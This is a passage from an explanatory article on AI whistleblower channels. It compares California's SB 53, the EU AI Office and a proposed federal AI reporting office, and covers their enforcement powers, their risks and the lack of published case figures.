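An agency that receives a whistleblower's report would also need a legal basis for acting on it. According to LawAI, California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has broken no law. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' reports of critical incidents but has no clear power to make them change their behaviour, and no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risks. SB 53 could therefore protect a tester who reports a dangerous model that her company is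 selling lawfully, without giving anyone who receives her report the power to stop the sales.

The EU's AI Office is better placed. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 and can consult a panel of 60 independent AI experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. But the panel had only recently met for the first time when enforcement began, and an AI expert may not know whether a missing pathogen test matters.

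LawAI wants any federal law to create a similar channel, either a hotline or a government office for AI reports. Employees would know where to report concerns, and the office could hire specialists and learn to store dangerous information securely. In its guide to drafting such laws, LawAI suggested the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department then responsible for collecting information from frontier developers. Beri and Baker also wrote their study of 30 whistleblowers with such an office in mind.

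The main risk is that staff would depend on one office that might be slow, short of money or under political pressure to leave a company alone. A bill could reduce this risk by making the office the default while still protecting people who go to Congress or another regulator. The office might also receive few reports, in which case a small team inside an existing agency, with outside biologists and security experts on call, would make more sense.

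No published figures yet show how well any of these channels work. The Commission's August announcement didn't include the number of reports its tool had received. The directive requires countries to send the Commission yearly figures on reports and investigations, but this applies to national authorities, not to the AI Office. California's Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of employees' reports every year from 2027. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies publish the number of cases, their outcomes and how long each took. It would also help if California counted reports of dangers and reports of breaches separately, because only breaches clearly give the Attorney General something to enforce.
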